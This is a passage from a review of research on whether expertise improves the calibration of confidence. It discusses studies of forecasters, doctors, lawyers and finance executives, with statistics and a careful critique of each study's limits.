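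On the quantity questions, however, the experts were more accurate without giving narrower ranges, so they had a higher hit rate. McKenzie and colleagues thought this was an exception. They suggested that students had trouble making their ranges wide enough for the large numbers in the IT questions, whose correct answers averaged over 27 billion. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Together, the results from the two kinds of question suggest that knowledge improves calibration slightly or leaves it unchanged.

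In a second experiment, 136 other students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how the two groups had done. They correctly expected the experts' ranges to be narrower and closer to the truth. But they greatly overestimated how well the experts judged the limits of their knowledge, predicting a hit rate of about 75% when the actual rate was 44%. Their prediction for novices, 48%, was close to the actual 41%.

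McKenzie and colleagues suggest that experts may narrow their ranges because of how others respond to them. A client can see immediately that a range is narrow and therefore informative, but can check whether 90% ranges are right 90% of the time only after learning the answers to many questions. So experts may be praised for precision long before anyone notices that their ranges miss too often. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster had found a similar tendency in novices, whose ranges were narrower when their estimates were closer to the truth, so their hit rate stayed about the same.

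The participants had relevant knowledge but rarely made this kind of estimate. A student knows far more than an outsider about life at the university but has probably never needed to estimate what percentage of students come from San Diego. The experiment therefore tests what McKenzie and colleagues call domain knowledge, and provides little evidence about people who make the same kind of judgment every day.

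### Forecasts of exchange rates and share prices

Önkal, Yates and colleagues (2003), in *Professional vs. amateur judgment accuracy*, tested professionals on forecasts much closer to their work. They asked 40 professional forecasters and 57 sophisticated amateurs to predict exchange rates one day and one week ahead. The professionals were usually more accurate, although many amateurs outperformed many professionals. But according to McKenzie and colleagues' account of the study, the two groups' 90% ranges did not differ in hit rate or width. The hit rates were between 40% and 56%.

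Önkal and colleagues also asked people to estimate how many of their own 90% ranges would contain the true value. Professionals and amateurs both gave figures below 90% but above their real hit rates, so neither group fully believed the 90% label. A client might get a more realistic figure by asking a forecaster how many of their last twenty ranges they expect to be right.

Professional forecasters are not always more accurate than novices. In *A systematic comparison of professional exchange rate forecasts with the judgemental forecasts* (2006), novices who had seen only past values of the euro–dollar exchange rate made more accurate forecasts than professionals. The researchers compared forecasts that professionals had made in their work with forecasts that novices made in an experiment, so the two groups worked under different conditions. They also measured accuracy, not calibration. Still,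 the result shows that job title is an unreliable measure of skill in this field.

Additional training may even make calibration worse where outcomes are hard to predict. In *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) asked undergraduate and graduate students in finance courses to forecast quarterly changes in share prices and earnings. For share prices, students divided 100% among six possible outcomes, such as a rise of 5% to 10%. The graduate students were more overconfident than the undergraduates. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had given every outcome the same probability.

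Murphy's formula helps explain how students who know something about companies can do worse than a forecaster who makes the same forecast for every company. If people can hardly tell which shares will rise, each departure from the average rate worsens their reliability and adds almost no resolution. A student who has learned to analyse a company's accounts has more reasons to depart from the average, even if those reasons do not predict next quarter's price.

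The result is weak evidence about experts in general. McKenzie and colleagues call the graduate students only "semi-experts" and note that the two groups made very similar predictions. The students also distributed probabilities across fixed outcomes, which is a different task from choosing the ends of a range.

### Questions inside and outside a person's field

Another way to isolate expertise is to test the same people inside and outside their own field. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?*, gave psychology graduate students questions about psychology and about general knowledge. The students were well calibrated on both, so their training in psychology does not explain their good calibration. People who enter graduate school may be better than average at this kind of task, or the questions may have been at a difficulty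 where overconfidence is small.

In 1985, Keren found a similar limit in meteorologists, who were no better calibrated than students on general knowledge questions. Skill at judging the chance of rain apparently does not carry over to judging one's own general knowledge. The result also suggests that meteorologists' good calibration at work does not come from a generally cautious temperament, which should have helped them on the general knowledge questions too.

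Han and Dunning compared experts and non-experts more directly in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, which tested them in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall. They were appropriately more confident than non-experts when they were right, but they were also at least as confident when they were wrong.

These results are compatible. Suppose an expert answers 80% of questions correctly and is 90% confident in every answer, while a novice answers 60% correctly and is 80% confident in every answer. The expert is overconfident by 10 points and the novice by 20. But when they are wrong, the expert is 90% confident and the novice only 80%. A client would get fewer wrong answers from the expert, but no more warning when an answer is wrong.

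The experts' overall advantage may also be a product of the hard–easy effect. *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, describes what appears to be the same research. According to this second-hand account, the experts' better calibration disappeared once the researchers adjusted for question difficulty, and the experts then seemed more overconfident than ordinary citizens.

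### Learning more about the same case

Some researchers have studied the effect of knowledge by giving people more of it. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a description of a real patient's life in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient's personality and behaviour and stated how confident they were. Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right.

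Between the first part and the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, so overconfidence grew from about 7 points to 25. By the end, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, more than 90% of the participants were overconfident. The extra details seem to have made the patient easier to imagine without helping anyone answer the questions. Griffin and Tversky's theory predicts this, because such details add to the strength of the evidence but not its weight.

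Oskamp's experiment has important limits as evidence about expertise. All the questions concerned one patient, so a misleading detail in that patient's history could have affected every participant's answers. Reading more about one patient also differs from having treated hundreds, an experience that might teach a psychologist how little such histories reveal.

*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) varied both general medical knowledge and information about each case. Eighty-six undergraduates diagnosed imaginary patients by choosing among four diseases. Some had no preparation, some studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and the rest could consult the sheet throughout. The students saw one group of symptoms at a time and gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating after each. In the second experiment, they could stop before seeing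 all the symptoms.

| Preparation | Overconfidence, first experiment | Overconfidence, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 points | 19 points |
| Sheet for five minutes beforehand | 33 points | 31 points |
| Sheet available throughout | 6 points | 12 points |

The figures are averages over the three stages. Students who had studied the sheet briefly were the most overconfident in both experiments. When first given the chance to ask for more symptoms, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

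In the first experiment, however, these students were also about 9 points less accurate than the unprepared students. Their overconfidence was 16 points higher, so only about 7 of those points came from greater confidence. It is unclear why studying a list of symptoms would make diagnosis worse, but each group had only 27 to 30 students, so chance could partly explain the result. In the second experiment, the groups did not differ reliably in accuracy, so greater confidence was the main cause of the difference in overconfidence.

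The group with the sheet available throughout is also a poor substitute for experts, because they could look up the symptoms but did not have years of knowledge. The second experiment is not an independent replication of the first, because the same students took part and stayed in the same groups. Hong and colleagues publicly documented their hypotheses only after analysing the data. The experiments support the claim that a little knowledge can raise confidence too much, but provide much less support for the claim that extensive knowledge corrects this.

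The two experiments also did not clearly reproduce Oskamp's result. In the first, average overconfidence rose from 15 points after the first symptoms to 21 after the last, but the increase could have been due to chance. In the second, it rose from 18 to 21 points. Oskamp's participants read long biographical passages, while these students read a few symptoms chosen to make the correct disease easier to identify. Additional information may increase overconfidence mainly when it is vivid and irrelevant, although neither study tested that explanation.

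### Teaching calibration directly

If knowledge of a field does little for calibration, people might still learn calibration as a separate skill. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 questions with probabilities in each of 11 sessions, and gave them detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

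The training transferred modestly to several related kinds of probability judgment and not at all to two others. One explanation for both the speed of the learning and its limited transfer is that people discovered a simple correction, such as saying 80% when they felt like saying 90%. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein raised the concern that this is generally true of successful attempts to reduce overconfidence. People may learn which way to move their numbers without gaining a better sense of what they know.

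Such a correction is still useful to someone who relies on the numbers, but only on tasks where people are overconfident by a similar amount. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions, so lowering every number there would make calibration worse.

General warnings that people may be wrong seem to reduce overconfidence less than detailed feedback, which also shows them how wrong they are. In *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978), participants in eight experiments made a variety of judgments and were almost uniformly overconfident, even when the researchers warned them that the tasks were difficult.

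### Why the bridge and range studies disagree

Keren's bridge experts were much better calibrated than amateurs, while the experts in the range studies were little or no better than novices. The most obvious explanation is practice at the task. A tournament player judges the chances of thousands of contracts, soon sees whether each succeeds, and can apply what they learn to later contracts because the cases are similar enough. An IT professional rarely estimates what percentage of Americans bank online and may never learn the answer. The studies of meteorologists and laboratory training support this explanation, because good calibration on a practised task did not fully transfer to other tasks.

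Feedback also affects whether people should expect to be well calibrated. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that, without feedback, people whose probabilities are consistent with one another should expect good calibration on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent. McKenzie and colleagues asked what percentage of Americans went online every day, had ever been online and used online banking. A professional who overestimated how quickly the internet had spread could miss all three questions for that one reason, and learning the first answer would have helped to correct the others. Such linked errors are unlikely to explain hit rates near 40% among 135 people, unless most of them made the same mistakes. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that earlier findings of widespread overconfidence were still valid.

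Practice and feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because the amateur bridge players also practiced and saw the result of every contract, but their forecasts were still too extreme. Keren's experts may have played far more deals, paid closer attention to probabilities, or had the greater skill needed to learn from what they saw. They probably differed from the amateurs in all of these ways, so it is impossible to tell from his results which one mattered.

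The currency forecasters are a harder case for this explanation. They worked in the field and could check exchange rates every day, but their ranges were no better calibrated than amateurs' ranges. The kind of feedback may matter. A forecaster who expects the dollar to rise can easily see whether it did. To learn whether their 90% ranges are too narrow, they would have to write down many ranges and count the misses, which their job may never require. The amateurs in that study were also sophisticated, so the difference in relevant experience may have been smaller than the job titles suggest.

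The form of the question also matters. Bridge players gave a probability for a single yes-or-no event, while the other studies asked people to give a range. People are usually much less overconfident on two-choice questions than when they give ranges, so experts may learn good calibration much more easily for yes-or-no events. No study described here tested this by asking the same experts for both kinds of judgment in their own field.

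Even within bridge, good calibration may be limited to some kinds of prediction. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how skilled they were relative to others and remembered their past performance without bias, but they still expected to do better than they did. Predicting a session score, which tests for overestimation, is a different task from estimating the probability that one contract will succeed. Players may learn to judge contracts accurately and still overestimate their session results.

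## Weather forecasters, doctors and lawyers judging single cases

Weather forecasters, doctors and lawyers get very different feedback on their judgments of single cases. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. A doctor who sends a coughing patient home with antibiotics may never learn whether the patient had pneumonia. A lawyer learns how a case ended, but often months later, and the result depends partly on the lawyer's own work. If calibration comes from practice with prompt, clear feedback, forecasters should be the best calibrated of the three. Comparing them is an imperfect test of this, though, because some kinds of case are also easier to predict than others.

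### Rain and temperature

The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain to the public since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, wrote that meteorology was apparently still the only field where experts regularly did this. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed results from everyday forecasting and experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable (well-calibrated) probabilities for rain and temperature.

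Checking a rain forecast requires agreement on what the number means. The official definition was the average chance of measurable rain or snow at any given point in the forecast area, which the Weather Service could check against one official gauge. But when Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 forecasters, many preferred other definitions and often used them. Suppose scattered showers are certain to reach a city but will wet only a fifth of it. The chance of rain somewhere in the city is 100%, while the chance at the gauge is 20%. A forecaster who gave the first number would look overconfident when checked against the gauge, even if they understood the weather correctly.

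An experiment in St Louis showed that forecasters' skill was closely tied to the probability they issued every day. Fourteen forecasters estimated the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain somewhere in the area must be at least as likely as rain at any one gauge. In 89% of 770 sets of forecasts, they gave the area the same probability as the gauge where they thought rain was most likely, and in another 8% they gave it a lower one. The lower probabilities were logically impossible, but the equal ones may sometimes have been nearly right, because winter storms often cover a whole city. The forecasters were much more consistent about quantities closer to the official one. In 93% of cases, for example, their average probability for a point matched the share of the area they expected to get wet, as it should.

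Temperature forecasts can be compared with the narrow ranges that most experts give. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) studied four Denver forecasters with an average of 26 years of experience. Whenever they were on public forecasting duty between August 1972 and March 1973, the forecasters predicted the next high and low temperatures. Each began with a middle value that they judged the actual temperature was equally likely to be above or below.

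Two of the forecasters then chose ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the temperature. They did this by repeatedly dividing the possible temperatures into two equally likely parts, and checked the result by asking themselves, for example, whether the temperature was as likely to fall inside the 50% range as outside it. The other two forecasters gave the probability that the temperature would fall within fixed ranges, 5°F and 9°F wide, centred on their middle value.

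| Task | Average width | Average stated probability | Share containing the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a 50% range | 6.2°F | 50% | 45.5% |
| Choose a 75% range | 11.7°F | 75% | 73.5% |
| Give a probability for a fixed range | 5°F | 60% | 46% |
| Give a probability for a fixed range | 9°F | 80% | 66% |

The forecasters who chose their own ranges were very well calibrated. Their 75% ranges contained the true value almost three times in four, whereas the experts' 75% ranges in the Covid-19 survey contained it less than half the time. The forecasters who used fixed-width ranges were overconfident by 14 points at both widths.

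All four forecasters' middle values were about equally accurate, so skill does not explain the difference. Their root-mean-square error was 4.9°F, which serves as σ in the earlier formula for hit rates. If we treat the forecasts as normal distributions, the forecasters who chose their own ranges behaved as if they believed σ was between 4.6°F and 5.1°F, while those with fixed ranges behaved as if it was only 3.0°F to 3.5°F.

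Choosing a range may have made the forecasters think harder about how much the temperature could vary. But each forecaster used only one format, so the two who chose their own ranges may have been better calibrated to begin with. Even those two differed, as the temperature fell within 37.5% of one forecaster's 50% ranges and 52.9% of the other's. That gap is as large as the overconfidence of the forecasters with fixed ranges, so the experiment cannot show that the format made the difference. Murphy and Winkler cautioned against generalising from four people.

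The good overall figures combine well-calibrated shorter forecasts with overconfident longer ones. For temperatures about 24 hours ahead, only 39% of the 50% ranges and 67% of the 75% ranges contained the actual temperature. For temperatures about 12 hours ahead, the figures work out at 52% and 80%. The forecasters widened their 50% ranges by only a quarter of a degree for the longer forecasts, so they apparently failed to allow for the extra uncertainty, even though they saw the outcome every day.

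Denver's weather records provide a benchmark, because anyone could use the middle half of September temperatures from the previous five years as a 50% range for a September day. Such ranges averaged 14.8°F wide, more than twice the width of the forecasters' ranges, and were less well calibrated. The forecasters who chose their own ranges were therefore both skilled and calibrated. For the fixed ranges, however, the records gave better-calibrated probabilities than the forecasters did, but these probabilities were much lower, averaging only 23% for the 5°F range.

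The Denver experiment had no novices for comparison, so it cannot show that knowledge of the atmosphere produces calibration. By then the Weather Service also routinely gave its forecasters computer-generated statistical forecasts as guidance, which may account for some of their calibration on the job. Practice probably matters too, since Keren found that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general knowledge.

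### Doctors with real patients

Doctors get much less complete feedback. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) examined how doctors at an outpatient clinic judged patients who might have pneumonia. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they responded sensibly to how informative the presence or absence of each symptom was, and they appeared to correctly account for how common the disease was.

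In Murphy's formula, these doctors had useful resolution but poor reliability, and someone with enough records could have corrected the poor reliability. The doctors may also have overestimated out of caution, because missing a case of pneumonia can do more harm than an unnecessary test. A doctor who says "60%" to justify an X-ray may not mean that six in ten such patients have pneumonia.

Doctors can miss this kind of error because they test only some of their patients. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 50% for each of 100 patients, but orders X-rays only for the 40 who look sickest. The X-rays show pneumonia in 20 of the 40, which seems to confirm the estimate. Six of the other 60 patients also have pneumonia, but they recover or see another doctor, so this doctor never finds out. The true rate among all 100 is 26%. More years of the same feedback would make the doctor more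 confident in the 50% estimate without making it more accurate.

*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) states that doctors rarely get feedback on individual diagnoses, particularly wrong ones, and often take silence as a sign that they were right. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, many illnesses may be regular enough to learn from, but doctors often lack the chance to learn.

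Doctors do not always appear overconfident with real patients. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* (2016) followed residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, through 55 medical cases. Their final diagnosis agreed with the senior physician's in 93% of cases. When the final diagnosis was one they had suspected from the start, they rated it "practically certain" about two-thirds of the time. These figures do not show the large overconfidence common in experiments. However, both doctors could make the same mistake, so the senior physician's diagnosis is not an independent check. The final judgment is also easier than an early one, because doctors have usually gathered the evidence they want by then.

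### Written cases and photographs

Most clinical studies of confidence use written cases or pictures instead of patients, so that all participants can judge the same cases and the researchers know the right answers. But the researchers choose the cases, often for their difficulty, and participants usually cannot examine a patient, ask questions or wait to see whether the symptoms change.

In one experiment, 118 US general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They saw each patient's history first, then the physical examination and then test results, and recorded their diagnoses and confidence at each stage.

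| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points on the harder cases, but confidence fell by less than one point on the scale. This is an extreme form of the hard–easy effect, and it matters in practice because the more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. But there were only two harder cases, and nearly every doctor misdiagnosed each one, so the result may reflect those cases more than doctors in general. The experiment also didn't include a less experienced group for comparison.

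The doctors were overconfident by 58 points on the harder cases only if we read 6.4 out of 10 as 64%, and a rating of this kind is not a probability. One doctor may use "6" to mean "more likely right than wrong", and another may use it to mean "fairly unsure". Ratings can show whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy, but to measure over- or underconfidence we have to assume that people use the scale as a probability.

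*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) surveyed anaesthesiology residents, who answered 81% of the questions correctly but said they were confident in only 64% of their answers. The paper describes this 17-point difference as underconfidence. However, the residents were right on 91% of the answers they were confident in and 63% of the others, so they would be perfectly calibrated if "confident" meant "about 91% sure" and "not confident" meant "about 63% sure". We can't tell from yes-or-no ratings whether the residents were underconfident or calibrated. The ratings do show good resolution, because the residents' confidence separated their better answers from their worse ones.

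### Does calibration improve with medical training?

*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison across career stages. Medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists viewed photographs of skin conditions. For each photograph, they chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence on something close to a real probability scale, from 33% (a guess) to 100%. Biopsies had established the correct diagnoses.

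| Group | Number of people | Overconfidence | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 14 | 14.8 points | 0.07 |
| Residents | 31 | 5.5 points | 0.23 |
| Board-certified dermatologists | 24 | 6.3 points | 0.35 |

The resolution figures here are a correlation called gamma, not Murphy's term. Researchers calculate gamma by pairing each of a person's right answers with each of their wrong ones, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs in which the person was more confident in the right answer, minus the share in which they were more confident in the wrong one. A value of 0.35 means that the person was more confident in the right answer in about two-thirds of these pairs, and 0.07 is hardly better than chance.

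The students were more overconfident than both groups of doctors, but they also got fewer diagnoses right, so the hard–easy effect alone could produce much of the difference. Comparing residents with certified dermatologists is more informative because their accuracy did not differ reliably. These two groups were also about equally overconfident, so certification and further experience did not go with less overconfidence.

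Resolution does seem to improve with training. The students could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones, whereas the residents and certified dermatologists could do so to some extent. The gap between those two groups of doctors could be due to chance. The doctors' advantage over the students fits Kruger and Dunning's idea that people need knowledge to recognise their own mistakes, but contrasts with Han and Dunning's finding that experts had no better resolution than non-experts. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) also found useful resolution among 113 internal medicine residents, whose average confidence was 0.89 standard deviations higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

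Experts with partial resolution can still make dangerous errors. Ten of the photographs in the dermatology study showed melanoma, a serious skin cancer. Participants identified it 63% of the time, with average confidence of 69%. In 12% of the melanoma judgments, they missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing. These figures are not estimates of how often dermatologists miss melanoma, because with a real patient they would have a medical history and could examine the skin through a magnifying instrument.

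An older study found that students had an advantage over doctors. *You think the diagnosis is correct*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes a study that Friedman and colleagues published in 2005, in which faculty internists, residents and medical students diagnosed difficult cases. The researchers measured confidence by whether participants would have sought help with the diagnosis at that point. They counted confidence as matching the result if someone was right and would not have sought help, or was wrong and would have.

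| Group | Confidence matched the result | Mismatches that were overconfident | Overconfident cases, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 64% | 36% | 13% |
| Residents | 63% | 41% | 15% |
| Students | 78% | 25% | 6% |

The last column multiplies the share of mismatches by the share of mismatches that were overconfident. Friedman attributed the students' success to the cases being far too hard for them, which they knew. A student who gets every case wrong and always asks for help has no mismatches and scores 100%, even without being able to tell one case from another. But students still had the highest agreement after the researchers corrected for matches expected by chance, at 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for faculty and 0.23 for residents. Faculty made more correct diagnoses than residents but were hardly better at knowing which ones were correct.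 Both groups of doctors were needlessly doubtful more often than they were overconfident.

Whether people ask for help also depends on more than how confident they are. A doctor who is 90% sure may still want a second opinion if a mistake could kill the patient, and a student may ask because students are expected to. Friedman's results are therefore better evidence about when people would act on their doubts than about how well calibrated they were.

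Two recent studies used rating scales to compare confidence across experience levels. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose ear conditions from 21 photographs and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Doctors with at least 11 years of experience were right 69% of the time, with average confidence of 4.2. Those with five years or less were right 61% of the time, with average confidence of 3.7. Confidence rose with accuracy, but the scale cannot show whether it rose by the right amount. The students were right 64% of the time, but their confidence is less clear. The main results put it at 4.0, above that of the newer doctors, but a separate breakdown by type of image implies that the students were the least confident group.

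The doctors and students then judged the same photographs again with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions and deliberately made three of the 21 wrong. On those three photographs, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, while average confidence stayed at 3.2.

The other study, *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (Ali, Zahra and colleagues, 2025), gave seven illustrated cases to 71 dentists and 181 students. Higher confidence generally went with better answers. Each extra point on a ten-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.27, which would raise a 50% chance to 56%. But participants were more confident about a case of facial paralysis, which 35% got right, than about a case of shingles, which 54% got right. Many recognised the paralysis but chose the wrong side of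 the face. A single misleading case can therefore make confident people look poorly calibrated, as trick questions do in general knowledge tests.

### Feedback for doctors in training

If doctors are poorly calibrated because they rarely learn the outcome, giving them feedback should help. In an earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues, participants who saw the correct diagnoses for three practice cases were better calibrated on three new ones. But the cases were easy, so participants may simply have noticed that they were usually right and given high confidence ratings from then on.

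Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues therefore tested the idea again with harder cases in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021). They randomly assigned 69 first-year residents in general practice to see or not see the correct diagnosis after each of 12 written cases. Staal and colleagues had 116 medical interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays with no feedback, with only "right" or "wrong", or with the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognise it. The interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

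*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested reflection rather than feedback. Final-year medical students diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions. One group then listed evidence for and against their diagnosis and considered two alternatives, while the other did a word-search puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

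| Study and group | Accuracy | Confidence, as a percentage | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn: no feedback | 42% | 64% | +22 |
| Kuhn: correct diagnosis shown | 43% | 58% | +15 |
| Staal: no feedback | 49% | 57% | +8 |
| Staal: right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 |
| Staal: explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 |
| Costa Filho: puzzle | 38% | 59% | +20 |
| Costa Filho: reflection | 50% | 64% | +15 |

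All three studies used rating scales, so the percentages are converted from ratings, and small differences in the last column mean little. In the X-ray trial, feedback raised accuracy by 16 to 19 points and confidence by only about 6. The interns' confidence came to match their results mainly because they had become better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own accuracy.

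Their own measure of calibration has the same limitation. It tracks how closely confidence and accuracy moved together across interns, which is closer to resolution than to calibration. By that measure, both kinds of feedback helped on easy X-rays but neither helped on difficult ones. The test included only two difficult cases, however, and the interns took it immediately after the feedback, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasts.

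Reflection also made the students' final diagnoses more accurate, but the differences in confidence and calibration could both have been due to chance. Across both groups, the students were well calibrated on the six photographs they found easiest and overconfident by 36 points on the six they found hardest. The researchers sorted the photographs by the students' own results, which accounts for some of this difference.

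The general practice trial comes closest to isolating calibration, because the two groups were equally accurate. Residents who saw the correct diagnoses were less confident, and were overconfident by 15 points rather than 22, but this difference could also have been due to chance. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that feedback did not improve calibration and may have made residents too doubtful of their correct diagnoses.

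That last conclusion is weaker than it looks, because neither of the trial's main measures can show that feedback made the residents' calibration worse. One measure covered only correct diagnoses, where confidence can only be perfect or too low, so a person who is honestly 43% sure of every answer will seem underconfident on all the answers that prove right. The other was the absolute difference between confidence and the result, which is not a proper scoring rule, so residents can score better by misstating their confidence. The results do suggest that feedback lowered confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones, which would be a loss of resolution.

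These trials also gave feedback on single diagnoses, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's successful training gave people feedback on their calibration over many answers. A doctor who learns that one diagnosis was wrong cannot tell whether "80% sure" was a mistake, because a well-calibrated doctor would be wrong about one in five such diagnoses.

### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

Studies of lawyers avoid two weaknesses of the clinical studies because they have collected real probabilities about real cases. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked US attorneys to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each attorney stated a minimum goal for the case, such as an acquittal or a certain sum of money, and gave the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers interviewed them again after the cases ended and obtained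 results for 481 attorneys in 44 states.

On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of success, and 57% of them succeeded. Overconfidence of about seven points is modest for this field, but the errors were much larger at both ends of the scale.

| Stated probability | Number of lawyers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45% | 65 | Underconfident: average forecast 27%, success rate 48% |
| 46–55% | 97 | Well calibrated |
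| 56–65% | 65 | No reliable difference |
| 66–75% | 119 | Overconfident |
| 76–85% | 80 | Overconfident |
| 86–100% | 55 | Overconfident |

The statistical tests that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues report imply success rates of very roughly 57% for lawyers who put their chance of success at 76–85%, and 70% for those who put it at 86–100%. Clients whose lawyers were almost certain of success thus did somewhat better than clients whose lawyers were pessimistic, but the difference was much smaller than the forecasts suggested. A rough calculation from these figures gives a Brier score of about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 a lawyer would get by saying 50% for every case.

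The kind of random error that Erev and colleagues described could produce much of this pattern, but it would not by itself explain why the average forecast was too high.

Experience made no visible difference to lawyers' overconfidence. Those with up to ten years in practice put their chance of success at 65% on average and succeeded 57% of the time. Those with more than ten years put it at 63% and succeeded 55% of the time, so both groups were overconfident by about eight points. Among lawyers who were very confident of success, experienced ones were just as overconfident as less experienced ones.

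This is good evidence that years in practice do not improve lawyers' calibration, but weaker evidence about competence. The experienced lawyers were no more successful than the others, so years in practice may not have measured skill at all. Experienced lawyers may also have taken harder cases or set more ambitious goals, which would hide greater skill. Nobody recorded how many similar cases each lawyer had handled. An earlier Dutch study by Marijke Malsch found that criminal lawyers who handled more cases of a particular kind each year were better calibrated, although years in practice again made no difference. Repeated experience with similar cases may therefore improve calibration even if general experience does not.

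Women in the US study were overconfident by about one percentage point and men by about nine, even though the women had on average half as many years of experience. Both groups made almost the same forecasts, so the difference came from their success rates, which were 64% for women and 55% for men. That gap could be due to chance, but Malsch had also found that female lawyers were better calibrated, which makes chance less likely.

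The lawyers' role in a case seems to have mattered more than their experience. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs and civil defendants both gave an average forecast of 65%, but the plaintiffs' lawyers succeeded 52% of the time and the defendants' lawyers 63%. Both sides of a case can succeed because each lawyer sets a minimum goal and most cases end in a settlement. Unlike weather forecasters, who have no stake in whether it rains, lawyers have to argue for their clients and often need to appear confident to attract them, so some may come to believe their own arguments.

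Asking for counterarguments did not reduce the lawyers' overconfidence. The researchers asked some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail and then give a probability, a method that had reduced overconfidence on general knowledge questions. These lawyers' average forecast was 64.3%, the same as the others'. Eighteen of them declined to give any reasons.

Only 56% of the lawyers who gave a forecast also provided a usable result. Most of the missing cases had been postponed beyond the end of the study. If postponed cases tend to be harder or more complex, lawyers' true calibration could differ from these figures.

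The follow-up interviews revealed a further obstacle to learning from experience. The researchers asked the lawyers whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what it had been. Sixty-six per cent said they had, but only 57% had met the goal they originally stated. Of those who had fallen short, two-thirds were pleased with the outcome. The reported success rate was close to the 64% the lawyers had predicted, so a lawyer who kept no written record could believe that years of overconfident forecasts had been well calibrated.

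## Executives and economists forecasting markets and the economy

Quarterly surveys have recorded the forecasts of thousands of finance executives and professional economists. Both groups answer the same questions repeatedly, and the outcomes are public. If repetition and clear results are enough to teach calibration, these forecasters should be well calibrated.

### Chief financial officers and the stock market

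Every quarter, Duke University surveys senior finance executives in the US, most of them chief financial officers, and asks them to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. They give an 80% range, with a low figure that they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure that it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts from June 2001 to March 2011 and found that the return fell inside the range only 36% of the time.

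Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the record to 2017 and traced 14,800 forecasts to more than 2,800 individuals. They report a hit rate of 31.5% for the whole period and only 24% for the surveys after mid-2011. (Counting each traceable forecast equally gives 29% for the whole period.)

The CFOs were not generally too optimistic. Their best guesses averaged 5.0%, and so did the actual returns between 2000 and 2018, although that match depends partly on the period, since returns from 1990 onwards averaged 8.9%. Their error was about the spread. Their ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 points, while the real one was 17.1. For an 80% range, *z* in the hit-rate formula is 1.28, so the formula gives

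*H* = 2Φ(1.28 × 5.5/17.1) − 1 ≈ 32%.

This is almost exactly the reported hit rate, so the narrow ranges are enough to explain the misses.

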